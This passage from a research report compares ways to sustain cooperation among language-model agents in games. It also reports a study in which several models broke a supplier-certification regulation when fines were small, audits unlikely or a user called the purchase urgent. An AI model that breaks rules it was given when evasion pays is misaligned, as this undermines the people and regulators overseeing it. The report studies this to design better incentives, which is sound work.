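Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several of these approaches using six language models. The models played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player contribution game, a trust game, and a game in which two players try to undercut each other's price. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points and tested each combination of models that could meet in a game. They compared the following arrangements:

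- **Contracts:** agents proposed payments that would depend on their actions, voted on the proposals and could then accept or reject the winner.
- **Mediators:** agents proposed and voted on a mediator with a public plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegated to it and defecting otherwise. Each agent could then let the mediator act for it or choose for itself.
- **Repetition:** the same agents met again with 80% probability after each round and could see the last three rounds.
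- **Reputation:** agents changed partners every round and could see a new partner's recent actions. In a fuller version, they could also see the actions of that partner's past partners.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

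| Arrangement | All six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | Not tested |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |

In theory, contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller reputation system can all sustain full cooperation in these games, so the differences in results come from how the models used them. Contracts did better than mediators partly because two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator. One good contract proposal was also often enough for the whole group. In the contribution game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, most models' proposals did this only 50 to 67% of the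 time.

Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash, without extended reasoning, averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest it was sometimes too generous.

Reputation did poorly in *CoopEval* but greatly increased cooperation in RepuNet, where agents could cut ties with bad partners and some had instructions to put the group first. In *CoopEval*, agents could not choose their partners, so they could punish a defector only by defecting themselves, which damaged their own records. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. The comparison suggests that reputation works better when agents can use it to choose partners.

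*CoopEval* didn't test fines, so its ranking can't show whether contracts work better than deposits or other penalties. When peers impose the fines, as in the groups that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied, punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each may leave it to the others. Teo found that letting agents punish one another didn't increase cooperation among Qwen2.5 models, which are small and old, although it does among people. Deposits and contracts don't rely on peers to punish because the penalty is automatic, but *CoopEval* also made enforcement perfect and free. Its 0.80 for contracts therefore doesn't account for mistakes by judges.

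### Whether agents respond to incentives

All these schemes assume that an agent chooses the option with the highest payoff. Language models sometimes react to a penalty in the opposite way to what this assumption predicts. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company while a state regulation applied to large purchases. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

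When the prompt said that a regulation required a certified supplier and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the prompt added that violators faced a $2,400 fine but audits were unlikely to catch them, its compliance fell to 34%. With a $7,200 fine and likely audits, compliance returned to 100%. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% when the prompt added the small fine, but five other models complied every time with or without that fine.

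Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. In the supplier experiment, a model that had treated the rule as binding may have started weighing the savings against the fine. If so, the model was responding to incentives, but the fine was too small. A deposit of 10 in the four-agent pool could have the same effect when *q* is 0.25, since an agent would gain 5 by withholding and lose only 2.5 on average. An inadequate deposit could therefore be worse than none, because it might lead an agent to withhold when it would otherwise have followed a rule to contribute.

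Evidence of enforcement had a large effect too. In a version with softer wording and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but it complied 92% of the time after it learned that another company had been fined. The theory can explain this, because the news is evidence that *q* is higher than the agent thought.

Other results fit the theory less well. When a user said that a purchase was urgent, none of the twelve models complied more than 9% of the time under the softer wording and small fine, although urgency didn't change the fine or the chance of an audit. Overall compliance across the main combinations of wording and fine also varied widely by model, from 43.5% to 89.5%. Each combination had only about 25 trials per model, so the individual percentages are rough. The agents were buying for a company under a state regulation rather than dealing with peers, and they might behave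 differently when the loss falls on another agent.

*CoopEval* provides better evidence that agents can respond to incentives, since the same models that almost always defected without a deterrent often cooperated with one. They mostly explained their choices by referring to their own payoffs and to what the other players would do. But they were told to maximise their points, and an agent with a vaguer goal might give points less weight. The sharing bonus in the earlier company experiment also helped some models much more than others.

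In *CoopEval*, changing the chance of another round between 70% and 90% had little effect on cooperation between the same two agents in the prisoner's dilemma. This wasn't a failure to respond to incentives. Any chance of at least 50% is enough to sustain cooperation in that game, so the theory doesn't predict a difference. Among agents that changed partners, however, cooperation was higher when another round was less likely, which the theory doesn't explain.

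A deterrent may still work on an agent that ignores it, because the owner provides the deposit. An owner whose agent keeps losing deposits has a reason to give it new instructions or switch to another model. *CoopEval* simulated this kind of pressure by letting the more successful models replace the others, which raised average payoffs under repetition from 0.59 to 0.99. But this pressure takes time to work, and it favours whatever behaviour the rules reward. If *q* is 0.25 and the deposit is less than 20, owners whose agents withhold will do best.
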